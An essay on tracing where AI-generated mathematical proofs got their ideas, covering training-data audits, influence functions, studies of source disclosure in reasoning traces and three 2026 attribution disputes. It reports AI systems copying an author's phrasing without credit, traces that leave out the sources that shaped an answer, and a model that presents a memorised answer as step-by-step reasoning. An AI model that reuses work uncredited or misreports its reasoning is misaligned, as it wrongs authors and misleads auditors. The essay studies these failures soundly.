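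OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company tried an internal model on the ten questions and judged at least five of its solutions likely to be correct. The model was still in training. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. These suggestions are themselves in-context sources, so the results are weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

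The First Proof organisers ran the second round themselves and published the systems' logs. They asked contributors to use AI on their problems only through services that retained no data. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they dropped two candidate problems because a model had found results in the literature that quickly gave the answer.

One of the retained problems, by Richard Schwartz, resembled a problem he had already solved in print. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions reused his phrasing, sometimes line by line, along with his term "T-patterns" and his labels B, T, D and H, without citing him. Wording this distinctive leaves little doubt that the systems drew on his paper or a close copy. Because the systems could download some papers as they worked, the match doesn't establish whether they learned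 the paper in training or read it while solving the problem, though the logs might.

In the third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, which an academic team built from several models, solved nine. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees scored attribution separately from correctness, and found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Both systems had web search on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Because the answers were secret, the systems couldn't have drawn on the contributors' own proofs, but they could have drawn on related papers that they had trained on or found online. The results make it more plausible that a model could reach a difficult proof without access to an unpublished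 draft, but they can't establish that it did so in a particular dispute.

#### Records of the training data

Developers could also keep records that an auditor can check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, call this Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints from the training run. A single seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data:

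s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_n) ∘ r).

Here d₁ to d_n are the documents, r is a random number, and ∘ joins strings end to end. H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably if one character changes. If the developer later altered a document in its records, the seed would change and produce a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

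An auditor can check whether a model was trained on the claimed data by comparing, for each checkpoint, the loss on documents the model had supposedly just trained on with the loss on documents held out of training. This works because a model usually fits its most recent training data unusually well, an effect the palimpsest test also relies on. If the auditor samples 1 percent of the data, these checks take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training run.

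Choi and colleagues' method can expose invented checkpoints and missing data, but small secret additions are much harder to detect. In experiments on GPT-2, adding 5 percent more data of a different kind to one segment of the training run caused a visibly larger change in the weights. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the addition was equivalent to about 1,600 twenty-page papers. A developer that secretly added only Brandt's note would almost certainly escape notice. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

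The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't generated yet. A hash can identify only an exact copy of a text. To show that Brandt's lemma was absent, an auditor would have to search the data itself, including synthetic text and any user conversations, for every form the lemma might take.

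## What the two kinds of evidence say about the same answer

Finding Brandt's lemma in the training data would show that the model had been exposed to it, but not that the proof depended on her note. A reasoning trace and an influence score could both help show whether it did. A trace may mention a theorem or its author, while the training documents that most influenced a piece of reasoning are often anonymous examples of similar work.

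### Influential documents for reasoning tasks

The most direct evidence comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. Both models' reasoning questions included calculating the slopes of lines. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. They then used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each response, including its trace.

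Documents stating the answer reached the top 500 for 30 to 55 percent of the factual questions. For the reasoning questions, they did so for only 7.4 percent with the smaller model and for none with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that stated the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but ranked below the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing.

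The highly ranked documents often showed how to do the calculation. A formula or program for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One example was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. A document's score for one slope question also helped predict its score for another with different numbers, which was not true of most pairs of factual questions.

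A document that shows a method can influence a response more than one that contains the answer. Suppose a model calculates the slope of the line through (3, 5) and (7, 17) as (17 − 5)/(7 − 3) = 3. Training on a web page that includes "the slope is 3" makes only the last number in the response more probable. A JavaScript function for calculating slopes contains none of these numbers, but training on it makes the whole pattern of two subtractions and a division more probable. An influence score adds up the effects on every token of the response, so the function can easily rank higher.

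The model has little reason to mention the function in its trace, because it can apply the formula without recalling any page it learned from, and readers don't expect a citation for the slope of a line. There may also be no single page worth naming. After adjusting for how predictable each response was, Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers.

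The researchers could search only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, and they are probably right. It is much more plausible for research mathematics, where the sample would probably have missed an obscure source like Brandt's note.

A proof that uses her lemma may also combine the two kinds of task, since stating the lemma is more like recalling a fact, while adapting it to a new network is more like calculating a slope. An auditor should therefore score the passage that states the lemma separately from the passage that adapts it. Her note might rank highly for the first and not at all for the second, and an auditor who scored only the whole proof could miss this difference.

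A trace can look like reasoning when the model is recalling an answer. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that solved a problem, then solved it again after the researchers reduced the question to a few keywords. It still wrote out a full chain of thought, though the keywords gave it hardly enough information to solve the problem. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised it. Similarly, if a model derives Brandt's lemma step by step in its trace, that is only weak evidence that it didn't learn the derivation from her.

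### Influence on mathematics and code

Later studies have mostly examined fine-tuning, where the training set is small enough to score every example. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems with traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Hard problems in both subjects influenced mathematics more than easy ones, while easy coding tasks had the most influence on code. When the researchers replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding tasks with easy ones, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10 to 20 percent, or about three more correct answers out of 30.

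Kou and colleagues also measured the influence of single sentences by deleting each one from a training example and recalculating the example's score. Sentences that began a search for another approach after the trace had already reached a correct answer helped with both subjects. The most influential single tokens for mathematics were logical connecting words. A habit of trying a second method influences a proof, but it has no author who could be credited in a trace.

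Training data on another subject can also influence an answer. Lee and colleagues, who found that rankings of single documents don't carry over between runs of their arithmetic models, pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either. They then gave both models the same arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Scoring only the arithmetic documents would miss this difference, and a trace with correct sums wouldn't reveal it.

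Influence scores from one model may be a poor guide to another. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used scores from a Llama model to remove about 10 percent of a set of mathematics examples. Trained on the remaining examples, Llama solved 81.1 percent of a set of school-level problems, compared with 78.4 percent after random removal. A Qwen model trained on the same selection had no consistent advantage. They trained each model only once per selection, so small differences could be noise. Still, an outsider who can't examine GPT-6 Astra shouldn't assume that scores from a downloadable model describe it.

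### Tracing sentences to a teacher model

A distilled model trains on the traces of a larger model, called its teacher. Researchers can test whether a sentence in the distilled model's trace resembles the teacher's work. Of the existing methods, this comes closest to linking the steps of a trace to a training source.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compare three models: the teacher, the student before it learned from the teacher, and the distilled student afterwards. The distilled student writes a trace. The researchers then feed the trace to all three models and calculate the probability that each gives to every sentence, given the text before it. To avoid penalising long sentences, they take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

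p = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_m) / m).

They classify each sentence by applying these rules in order:

- If the three probabilities all lie within 0.1 of one another, the sentence is shared.
- If the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, the sentence comes from the teacher.
- If the original student's probability is higher by more than the threshold, the sentence comes from the student.
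- Otherwise, both models could already have written the sentence, and distillation changed its probability, usually by raising it. The researchers call it boosted.

Suppose the distilled student gives a sentence a probability of 0.62, the teacher 0.58 and the original student 0.21. The gap between the teacher and the original student is 0.37, so the sentence counts as the teacher's. In the models Liu and colleagues tested, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the positions they examined. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of a trace, where the model analyses the question and makes a plan.

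A strong teacher might give any correct step a higher probability than a weak student, even if the student learned the step elsewhere. The researchers partly addressed this by testing a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 against the wrong teacher, gpt-oss-120b, which is also good at mathematics. The method then attributed far fewer sentences to the teacher. This result is encouraging, but choosing between two candidates is much easier than finding an unknown teacher. The method also needs token probabilities from all three models, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial systems.

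A model's style alone can point to its teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that student models keep some of their teachers' sentence patterns, measured as sequences of parts of speech. Such patterns could help show that one company trained a model on another's outputs, but they aren't evidence of where a mathematical idea came from. Even a perfect match would identify only the teacher, not the teacher's sources.

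### Combining the two

Some researchers use training-data evidence to study traces. Ruis and colleagues scored the influence of documents on whole responses, including the traces, but did not check whether the traces named any of the influential documents. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, 2025) examined how often each token of a trace appears with other text in the pretraining data. They found that memorised associations with nearby text accounted for up to 67 percent of wrong tokens. The same kind of association could also produce a name, such as "Shafarevich" after "Golod".

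Other work traces influence only within the context. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove one piece of the prompt or trace at a time and measure how the probability of every later step changes. This could show which steps relied on Brandt's note if the model had opened it, but not if her work was only in the training data, because there would be nothing to remove. An auditor could use this method to find the sentence that led to the lemma, then use influence functions to find the training documents that influenced that sentence.

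*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to report which dataset an answer came from when a developer turns on a debugging mode. A researcher could compare those reports with influence scores, but a dataset may contain thousands of papers, so the reports may not identify a particular one.

No published study seems to have tested whether the sources that models name in their traces are the ones that influence functions rank highest. The result would also depend on the attribution method, so the sources named in a trace could match one method's top-ranked examples but not another's. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal activity, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another about which training examples mattered.

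A trace and an influence score can conflict without either being wrong, because they are evidence of different things. The table also includes the other two kinds of evidence an auditor might have.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Access needed | Main error | What it means if a source doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Which sources did the model name as it worked? | The original trace | Omits sources that the model used | Very little |
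| Run-time logs | Which texts entered the model's context? | Complete records of prompts, searches, tool results and messages between agents | Includes texts that the model opened but didn't use | The model didn't read it while answering, if the logs are complete; nothing about training |
| Influence score | Which training documents made the answer more or less probable? | Model weights and the candidate documents | Ranks related text above the real source | Little, since duplicates or a poor estimate can also produce a low score |
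| Membership test | Was this text in the training data? | Answers or token probabilities from the model, and a valid comparison set | Mistakes familiar text for text seen in training | Little, especially for a short text seen once |

Of the evidence in the table, only complete logs can rule out a source with any confidence, and they can rule it out only from the context.

### What a silent trace is worth

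We can calculate how much a missing name should change an auditor's mind. Suppose that a trace mentions a source 25 percent of the time when the model used it and 1 percent of the time when it didn't. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. Now take 200 proofs, of which 100 used Brandt's note and 100 didn't. On average, 25 of the first hundred traces mention her and 75 don't, compared with 1 and 99 for the second hundred. So

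P(used | mentioned) = 25/(25 + 1) ≈ 96 percent,

P(used | not mentioned) = 75/(75 + 99) ≈ 43 percent.

A mention of Brandt raises the probability that the model used her note from 50 to about 96 percent, but finding no mention lowers it only to about 43 percent. The absence of a mention is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the note.

A mention is so informative here because the assumed rate of false mentions is only 1 percent. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models mention information in the prompt when it influenced their answer and when it did not. They gave eleven leading models questions with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as an influence if the model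 gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once without it. They counted it as having no influence if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or had rejected the suggestion when it was present.

Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini did so more often, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own answers, with the last line corrected to match the removal test results. The table applies the same calculation to their measured rates, again starting from even odds.

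| Case | Mentioned when used | Mentioned when not used | Probability of use after a mention | Probability of use after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 52% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 86% | 14% | 86% | 14% |

Of the eleven models, GPT-5 mini mentions suggestions most often, but its mentions provide almost no evidence. The trained Qwen model shows that the absence of a mention can be informative if a model reports its sources accurately enough. But these rates come from final answers to short questions, and the researchers could produce the correct labels only by removing the suggestion from the prompt.

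The starting odds matter too. If an auditor initially thought there was only a 1 percent chance that the model used Brandt's obscure note, a mention of it would raise the probability to about 20 percent under the illustrative rates. That would be a good reason to investigate, but not enough for an accusation.

Repeated runs help less than they would if each run were independent. If a model that used a source had an independent 25 percent chance of mentioning it in each run, ten traces without a mention would lower the odds that the model used it from even to about 6 to 100. But a model may consistently leave something out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes factors that consistently change a model's decisions, such as those on loan applications, without appearing as reasons in its trace. If a model never names who proved a lemma, a hundred traces without a name are no better evidence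 than one about whether it used that person's work.

Nobody knows either rate for training sources, because influence functions aren't accurate enough to establish which answers depended on a particular training document. False mentions could be common, since a model that learned the name "Brandt's lemma" from a textbook might use it in most of its traces. Both rates probably also depend on how famous the result is, so a single average would not be much use for an obscure note.

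### An experiment that would measure both

A researcher could find these rates by planting ideas in the training data. This would extend the method of Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained models with and without chosen facts but did not examine reasoning traces.

The researcher would first invent a technique for solving a class of problems, a paper that presents it, and an author for the paper. The technique should be useful, but some solutions shouldn't need it. One group of models would train on the paper and another would not, with several runs in each group. A third group would train on a textbook that explains the technique without naming the author, and a fourth on a textbook that names her. All the groups would also train on decoy papers, in which other invented authors discuss the same subject without giving the technique. The models would then attempt several hundred new problems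 without access to the papers.

Suppose the technique appears in 60 of every 100 solutions from the models that trained on the paper, and in 10 of every 100 from those that trained on neither the paper nor a textbook. Then about 50 of the 60 uses are due to the paper. If 24 of the 60 traces name the invented author, between 14 and 24 of them must be among those 50, so the disclosure rate is between 28 and 48 percent. The group that trained on the textbook with her name would show how often a model credits an author whose paper it never saw.

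The researcher would also score the documents with several attribution methods, using the passage of each solution that introduces the technique as the query. For each solution, the planted paper might rank near the top, appear in the trace, do both or do neither. Counting these four outcomes would show how often the two kinds of evidence agree, and the decoys would show how often each kind of evidence points to the wrong author. If the traces and the scores tended to miss the paper in different solutions, using both would find more sources than using either alone.

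Researchers can test many techniques in one pretraining run, which avoids the expense of pretraining a separate set of models for each. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes several experiments within one pretraining run of a model with about a billion weights. In one, the researchers replaced 0.09 percent of the training data with synthetic mathematics problems, and the model learned to solve harder problems than any it had seen. A researcher could similarly plant 200 techniques across ten runs, assigning each technique to five runs at random. Each run would then serve as a control for the techniques left out of it, about half the total.

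A model of that size may seldom name authors, and a trick for school-level problems is far simpler than Brandt's lemma. Developers could run a larger version by planting techniques in the training data of a model they already intend to build. That would measure the rates for a frontier model, but only for techniques invented for the test and found in a handful of its training documents.

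## Three disputes over the sources of AI mathematics

Mathematicians who complained about AI proofs in 2026 had published papers, company statements and their own records as evidence, but no planted techniques or control runs. The proofs in the three best-known disputes are correct, and the disagreements are about where the ideas came from.

### Sphere packing

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI released ten results, including a new upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, praises the result but objects to its citations in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026). He had noticed that an early step of the argument was already in a paper he wrote with Henry Cohn in 2016.

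The step belongs to a method that Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. To bound the density, one looks for a function f of distance that is never positive beyond some radius and whose Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, is never negative. The smaller the radius, the better the bound. Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, studied the best such functions with the Mellin transform,

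M_f(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(x) x^(s − 1) dx,

and used the identity

M_f̂(s) = π^(n/2 − s) × Γ(s/2) / Γ((n − s)/2) × M_f(n − s).

Here n is the dimension, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The identity reduces the Fourier transform to swapping s and n − s and multiplying by a known factor.

OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, the walkthrough that accompanied the ten proofs, introduces the same tool on its second page. It writes d for the dimension and X_g(t) for the Mellin transform of g at s = d/2 − it:

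X_ĝ(t) = π^(it) × Γ((d/2 − it)/2) / Γ((d/2 + it)/2) × X_g(−t).

Substituting s = d/2 − it into Cohn and Miller's identity gives exactly this formula. Anyone can therefore confirm that the formula has a precedent by comparing the two documents, without knowing anything about the model.

Cohn and Miller cite an earlier theorem for the identity, so their contribution was to apply it to these functions. They used it to study the functions' Taylor coefficients and a few special values in 8 and 24 dimensions. OpenAI's proof uses the transform at complex values of t, where the known factor no longer has size 1. A function built from f must have half its total size inside the radius, and the proof shows that almost none of it can lie within a radius smaller than about √d/π. This determines the best bound the 2003 method can give in high dimensions, a density of about 2^(−0.6044d). Scientific American's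 *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof depends on an argument that first appeared in the 2016 paper. That is fair for the use of the identity in this problem, but not for the identity itself, which is older, or for most of the steps that follow it in the proof.

OpenAI should still have cited Miller and Cohn. Miller reports that their 2016 paper was the first result when he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform". The walkthrough's 90-entry bibliography includes four works that Cohn co-wrote on related problems, but not the 2016 paper. For the identity, the walkthrough cites a 1971 textbook and an online handbook of mathematical functions. Those references are accurate, but a reader who followed them wouldn't learn that anyone had already used the identity in this problem.

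Miller also writes that his paper "was surely used in training" and asks what else could explain the similar passages. OpenAI probably trained on it, since it had been freely available for ten years. But the similarity adds little evidence of this, because a standard identity applied to the same functions looks much the same whoever applies it. OpenAI could settle whether it trained on the paper by searching its training text. The original trace might show whether the model thought of Cohn and Miller when it introduced the transform. The walkthrough can't show this, because it is a reconstruction, and the model that wrote it may have added the textbook reference.

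A spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. Miller added on August 16 that he had still heard nothing from the company. In the revised announcement, OpenAI treats attribution mainly as a matter of not presenting an AI system's work as a person's. It accepts responsibility for the proofs' correctness and hopes that mathematicians will "place them in context". OpenAI also says it respects the signers of the Leiden Declaration, but the declaration makes whoever publishes a result responsible for finding its sources.

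OpenAI had missed much larger pieces of earlier work the year before. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, the company claimed in October 2025 that its model had solved ten open problems from Paul Erdős's list. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of those problems and later helped check the unit-distance disproof, pointed out within days that the model had found whole solutions already in print. The executive who made the claim deleted his post. An accurate announcement would have described a successful literature search.

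Google DeepMind has warned of "subconscious plagiarism", a less visible version of this problem in which a model reproduces a published argument without identifying it as someone else's. The term fits Miller's complaint only if the model learned the step from his paper, which nobody has shown, but the missing citation needs correcting either way.

### Non-sofic groups

In another of the August results, OpenAI's model settled whether every group is sofic by constructing the first group known not to be. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes.

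The proof depends on two earlier papers, and press reports have differed over who wrote them. According to Thom, Gábor Kun alone wrote the first, which is about splitting networks into expanders (networks so well connected that separating any large part means cutting many links). Thom says he and Kun wrote the other, the 2019 paper, together. The Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, divides the credit the same way. In August, Scientific American corrected its article's description of Thom's part.

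Kun proved that the finite imitations of a group with property (T), a rigidity property, split into expanders after a small number of changes. Kun and Thom considered a product of two groups, K and J. If the part of the imitation that comes from K forms a single expander, then every finite part of J's multiplication table must occur exactly in some finite group. OpenAI's model used a J for which this is known to be false, so a single expander would produce a contradiction. But Kun's theorem gives many expanders rather than one, and much of the new proof deals with that difference. OpenAI's walkthrough cites both papers at the relevant steps.

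Thom's first complaint was about the announcement, which originally described the ten problems as having had no progress on the main result for at least a decade. He wrote to two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, that this description was "intellectually dishonest" because the proof relied crucially on a 2019 paper. Sellke largely agreed, and OpenAI changed the text.

In the same email, Thom asked two questions about conversations that he and a colleague in Dresden had held with ChatGPT over several months. One question was about training and the other was about access. Sellke's entire answer to both was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

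Thom let the matter rest until September, when OpenAI, in its statement about the Navier–Stokes proof, distinguished between looking up user data and training on it. He then realised he couldn't tell whether Sellke had denied both or only direct access, and he now calls the answer "materially misleading". Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on September 10 that OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts, and that he had not claimed to have proof.

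Sellke's answer may be true in both senses, but the two denials would need different checks, and he described neither check. Logs of the model's run would show whether it had opened the conversations. To rule out training on them, OpenAI would have to trace the conversations through its data selection and any synthetic text an older model had generated from them. Thom switched off model training in his account on June 29, about a month before the announcement. As he points out, the setting doesn't undo the use of earlier conversations, and users can't check that it works.

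Thom acknowledged that the techniques were public, but he still had a reason to ask. His approach with Kun was not the main approach to the problem. Methods from the theory of quantum games looked more promising because they had already settled two related questions. Choosing an unusual approach is evidence of influence only to the extent that the conversations made that choice more likely than the published papers already did.

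The walkthrough suggests how the model might have reached this route without the conversations. It lists several failed early attempts, including some that start from the algebras and undecidability results associated with the quantum-games work. If that account is accurate, the model turned to expanders after the more popular ideas had failed. But the walkthrough is a reconstruction, which can make a search look more orderly than it was.

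A search of the training data could settle whether the model was exposed to the conversations, but showing that they influenced the proof would be much harder. An influence score would have to separate their effect from that of two public papers that contain the same techniques, and existing methods often miss documents when several texts state the same thing. The evidence would be stronger if the proof contained an idea that Thom had discussed only with ChatGPT. The proof's crucial step, Proposition 2.3, doesn't seem to contain one. Thom calls it a clever use of the 2019 theorem and says its short proof required no new techniques.

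### Navier–Stokes

The dispute over the fluid equations also involves unpublished drafts that two mathematicians had put into OpenAI's Codex. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year trying to prove that such equations can "blow up", meaning that the predicted speed becomes infinite. They used several AI models, including Claude and Codex, in what they described as a personal collaboration.

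| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, under a smooth outside force |
| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen and sets the model to work on the open ones |
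| September 3 | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents complete a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations under a smooth outside force |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes its Lean verification and speaks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their Euler result, and Buckmaster publishes a statement |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its proof |
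| September 9 | OpenAI issues a stronger denial that it used Buckmaster's data |

Buckmaster alleges in his statement that OpenAI began its effort after learning of the pair's progress and then took the same approach. He also asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer. He writes, "I do not know whether our data was used," and "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He had not seen OpenAI's proof at that point.

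The pair's work could have influenced OpenAI through the rumour, through their method or through their drafts, and each would need different evidence.

#### The rumour

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours inspired its effort, and that it later realised they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Knowing that someone has solved a problem of this kind suggests that the time and money won't be wasted. But because this knowledge reached the people who chose the problems, an influence score can't detect it, and a trace would mention it only if someone had put it in a prompt.

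Buckmaster was also suspicious of the choice to use an outside force, since few people were pursuing that route. But two of the official problem's four versions (C and D) ask for a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave those two to some groups of agents and the other two to separate groups, so the agents would have considered forces without any tip.

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would be the best evidence on whether staff passed on anything they had heard. The opening prompts alone wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI gave the agents more information later. Nearly 100 agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. OpenAI says these later prompts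 drew on the agents' own results, but an auditor would need to read the prompts to confirm that.

#### The method

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two Spanish mathematicians build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined outside force was too rough to meet the prize problem's conditions. The remaining task was to keep the force smooth. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

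According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two proofs' approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck's claim that the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but adds that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both descriptions could be right if the broad similarity comes from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work and the details differ.

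OpenAI adds that even the Euler results are different, because its agents obtained a blowup with no outside force. That problem is harder, since a force of zero is smooth and a solution without a force therefore also solves the version that allows a smooth one. The agents couldn't have solved it merely by copying a proof that needs a force. These differences make copying unlikely, but a draft could still have given the model a useful idea that it then developed differently.

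A closer comparison should focus on how each Navier–Stokes or Euler proof keeps its force smooth, because the published work had not achieved that. If both proofs made the same arbitrary choices there, such as an odd constant or an unnecessary intermediate step, the public papers would be a poor explanation for the match. The labels that AI systems reused from Richard Schwartz's paper in First Proof were evidence of this kind. A shared strategy without such details would be much weaker evidence.

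#### The drafts

The agents finished two days before Buckmaster and Alpöge published, so they can't have taken the idea from the published version. The agents could read a cached copy of the internet, but it would have contained the pair's work only if someone had leaked it. That leaves the Codex sessions as a possible source, which could have reached the agents through their context or their weights.

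OpenAI denies the first possibility. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Complete logs could confirm this, but they would be enormous. While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A program could search the logs much faster for private files and for distinctive phrases from the drafts. OpenAI released a write-up of the proof and a Lean formalisation, but neither can replace the logs.

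OpenAI's position on training changed within a day. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but did not rule this out. The following evening it told the New York Times, in a statement that Smithsonian Magazine quotes, that the prompts Buckmaster had sent to Codex in the previous two months could not have affected the system at all, even through training.

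The second statement is stronger but covers less, because it reaches back only two months from September 9, to early July. That period includes the Euler breakthrough of August 15, probably the most valuable material in the sessions, but leaves out about ten months of a project that had lasted roughly a year. Before the breakthrough, the pair had already proved blowup under a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes flow through porous material. If they wrote that up in Codex before July, the denial doesn't cover an early example of the step that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been missing.

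The denial also refers only to Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's, and only to Codex, not other OpenAI products. "Prompts" might also exclude files that Codex opened or text that it wrote in reply. These gaps may be accidents of a short press statement, and OpenAI may have meant to cover everything. But the company's earlier position, that influence is unlikely but possible, still applies to material outside the denial.

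The quoted statement doesn't explain the two-month limit, but one plausible reason is that conversations take at least that long to pass through OpenAI's selection process and into a training set. The training dates alone wouldn't justify the denial, because OpenAI began training the new model after the August breakthrough and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the effort. An auditor would need to know when the company last added user data to any dataset used directly or indirectly to train the model, including the datasets for older models that generated synthetic text.

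De-identification doesn't remove the concern either because, as Thom observes, it may remove a name but leaves the mathematical idea. It could also make an audit harder, because OpenAI might no longer be able to look up the sessions by account and would have to search for their contents, including paraphrases.

Buckmaster can't do much of this himself. He knows his drafts well enough to pick out unusual passages, as most authors could not, but a membership test would require access to an internal model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could run the test for him or search its data for the passages he chose. Finding early drafts there would establish exposure, but not whether they made any difference to the proof. Existing influence methods aren't accurate enough to determine that for a model of this size. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the drafts and repeat the search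 for the proof, which had already cost several million dollars in computation, according to Quanta Magazine. Even then, a single failure to find the proof might be due to chance.

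## What an auditor can responsibly claim

An outside auditor can't retrain OpenAI's model with Buckmaster's drafts removed from the training data, and the company may never choose to. But anyone investigating a disputed proof, whether a journal referee, a hired expert or the earlier author, can still establish a good deal if they claim no more in each sentence than the evidence supports. People often break that rule. Miller showed that his 2016 paper contained a step of OpenAI's proof, then wrote that the company had surely trained on the paper. Sellke gave Thom one short denial to two questions that need different checks.

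### Wording for the five statements

An auditor can establish antecedence from the two texts and their dates alone. In the invented example, an auditor could write "Lemma 4 of the proof is the main result of Brandt's 1983 note in different notation." Writing "Brandt was the first to prove Lemma 4" would be riskier, because a literature search can miss older work, but "The earliest statement we found is Brandt's" is safe. The two texts alone can't support "The model took Lemma 4 from Brandt", because that is a claim about the model.

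The best evidence that a model was exposed to the note is a copy in the final, filtered training set. A copy in one of the developer's sources is weaker evidence. OpenAI lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, but it also filtered its training text. If Brandt's note is in the archive, the auditor can write "The note is in a public archive that OpenAI drew on", but not "GPT-6 Astra trained on the note". Even the first sentence is imprecise, because Common Crawl regularly releases new versions and the note may not be in the one OpenAI used. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that most developers don't specify which version they used.

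If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from Brandt's note without web access, the auditor can write, "The model trained on Brandt's note or on a text that quotes it." A membership test supports only a statement of probability, reported with the test's error rate.

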